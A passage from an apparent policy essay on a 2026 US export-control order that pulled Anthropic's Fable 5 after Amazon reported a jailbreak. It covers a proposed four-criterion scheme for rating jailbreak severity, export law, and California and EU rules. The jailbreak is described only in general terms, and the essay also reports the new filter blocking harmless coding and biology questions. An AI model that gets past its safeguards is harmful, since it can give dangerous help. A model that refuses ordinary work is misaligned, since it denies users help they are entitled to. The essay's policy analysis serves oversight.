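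The order also wasn't aimed only at foreigners. When Amodei told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that the rule meant Fable 5 could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. If officials wanted a full withdrawal, they should have said so in the letter and justified it.

### What the repair achieved

Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick said the controls ended after his department evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not publish that evaluation.

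The repair does not show that the original danger was serious. The filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. If the company's tests are right, users can still get those results. The repair is useful only if the same technique could have got something more dangerous from Fable 5, and nobody has publicly established whether it could.

The filter also blocks harmless work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. Anthropic acknowledged the extra interruptions to coding and promised to reduce them.

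Some effects of the order may outlast it. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Companies that test each other's models may also hesitate to report what they find. If a narrow finding can take a partner's product off the market overnight, a researcher's employer has a reason not to report the next one, which may be more serious.

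### Four criteria for rating a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe the jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The ratings below roughly apply it to Amazon's finding, based on Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts.

| Criterion | What gets a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
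| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts, beyond what existing tools can do | Low on the tasks tested, unknown on harder ones |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently narrow |
| Ease of use in an attack | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Low to moderate, because of the manual steps |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Low on 12 June, high within days |

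The last rating changed because people described the technique publicly while arguing about the order. A jailbreak's score should therefore include the date it was given, and someone has to update it.

Anthropic said it would use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and planned a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. The scoring system was still a proposal, and Anthropic expected to revise it as more partners commented.

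The proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 0 to 3. A well-known jailbreak that works instantly on every kind of task but adds nothing to existing tools would score 0 for capability gain and 3 on the rest. A powerful jailbreak known to only one research team might score 0 for discoverability and 3 on the rest. Adding the scores gives both jailbreaks a total of 9, although the first is harmless and the second could be disastrous if it leaked. Multiplying is worse, because both get zero and the dangerous jailbreak is rated harmless. A sensible rule would look at capability gain first, dismiss the jailbreak if there is none, and use discoverability only to decide how fast to act.

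The criteria also leave out several things an official would need to know:

- How sure the rating is. "Low" can mean that testers tried hard tasks and failed, or that they tried only easy ones.
- Whether the developer can detect and stop people using the jailbreak.
- What users would lose from each possible response.
- Who assigns the score. A developer rating its own product has a reason to choose low numbers, and some of Anthropic's partners are its investors or competitors.

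Measuring capability gain against existing tools can also hide growing danger, because each new release raises the baseline. If three companies in turn each release a slightly more dangerous model, raters may score a jailbreak of each as a small gain over the one before, while the total danger grows a lot. Raters could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the tools available in January 2026.

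Still, the four criteria would have improved the discussion on 12 June. Officials and Anthropic spent three calls disputing whether the finding was a real jailbreak. If they had tried to score it against the criteria, even crudely, they might have noticed that they had no data on capability gain on hard tasks and agreed on a test to measure it.

### What US export law required

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such letters to chip exporters, but that one covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

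The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither phrase specifies a probability, and nor does "may be effective" in the hydroxychloroquine authorisation. Commerce sent the letter without publishing its evidence, giving Anthropic a formal hearing or setting a review date.

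It is also doubtful whether the law covers access to a hosted model, because users send a question and receive an answer but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June.

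Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. With a lot of work, people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the US as an export.

A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

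Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could make better use of the same law by publishing the technical features that make a model a concern and applying them to every developer. Companies would then know the threshold before a launch, and outsiders could see whether officials applied it evenly. Even treatment was in question because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the restriction, but outsiders couldn't check this because the letter was private and gave no reasons.

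### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to create a voluntary system. Developers would be able to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early use. The system was not yet running when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The order set no test for withdrawing a model.

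Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. A company that joins that process to avoid an unexplained export letter is not really volunteering, and it still doesn't know what result would count against it.

In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that commercial pressure will rush any check a company must pass before launch. She would instead have evaluators examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. These reviews would also cover models that companies use internally, and would give officials results to consult when they receive a report like Amazon's.

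### State laws and the EU's powers

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to disclose information. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that had harmed nobody would probably not count as a critical incident. The state can seek fines in court but cannot use this law to order a model's withdrawal. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a usual reporting deadline of 72 hours. Unlike California's law, a draft federal bill would require outside audits, according to the Center for AI Safety, but it would also override local laws on AI development.

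Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern", based on an evaluation, before it can demand extra protections against a systemic risk. The Act requires only that a restriction or withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, though these measures do more damage if the concern is mistaken. By Hill's reasoning, they should have to meet the stricter test.

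| Legal route | Must officials state their grounds? | Hearing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Legal powers cited, evidence not given | None before the Fable 5 order | No date set |
| US executive order of 2 June | No power to withdraw a model | None provided | None provided |
| California's law | In court, if the state seeks a fine | In court | No power to withdraw a model |
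| EU AI Act | Yes, the exact grounds | Normally before the measure, with at least ten working days to respond | Prompt if officials acted without a hearing, otherwise no fixed date |

The EU's normal procedure would have been too slow for a real emergency. Its ten working days, counted from 12 June, would have ended on 26 June, the day the US began to relax its order. But in urgent cases the Commission can act before hearing the company, provided it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews its action. Under those rules, officials could still have taken Fable 5 offline on the evening of Friday 12 June, but they would have had to tell Anthropic exactly why.
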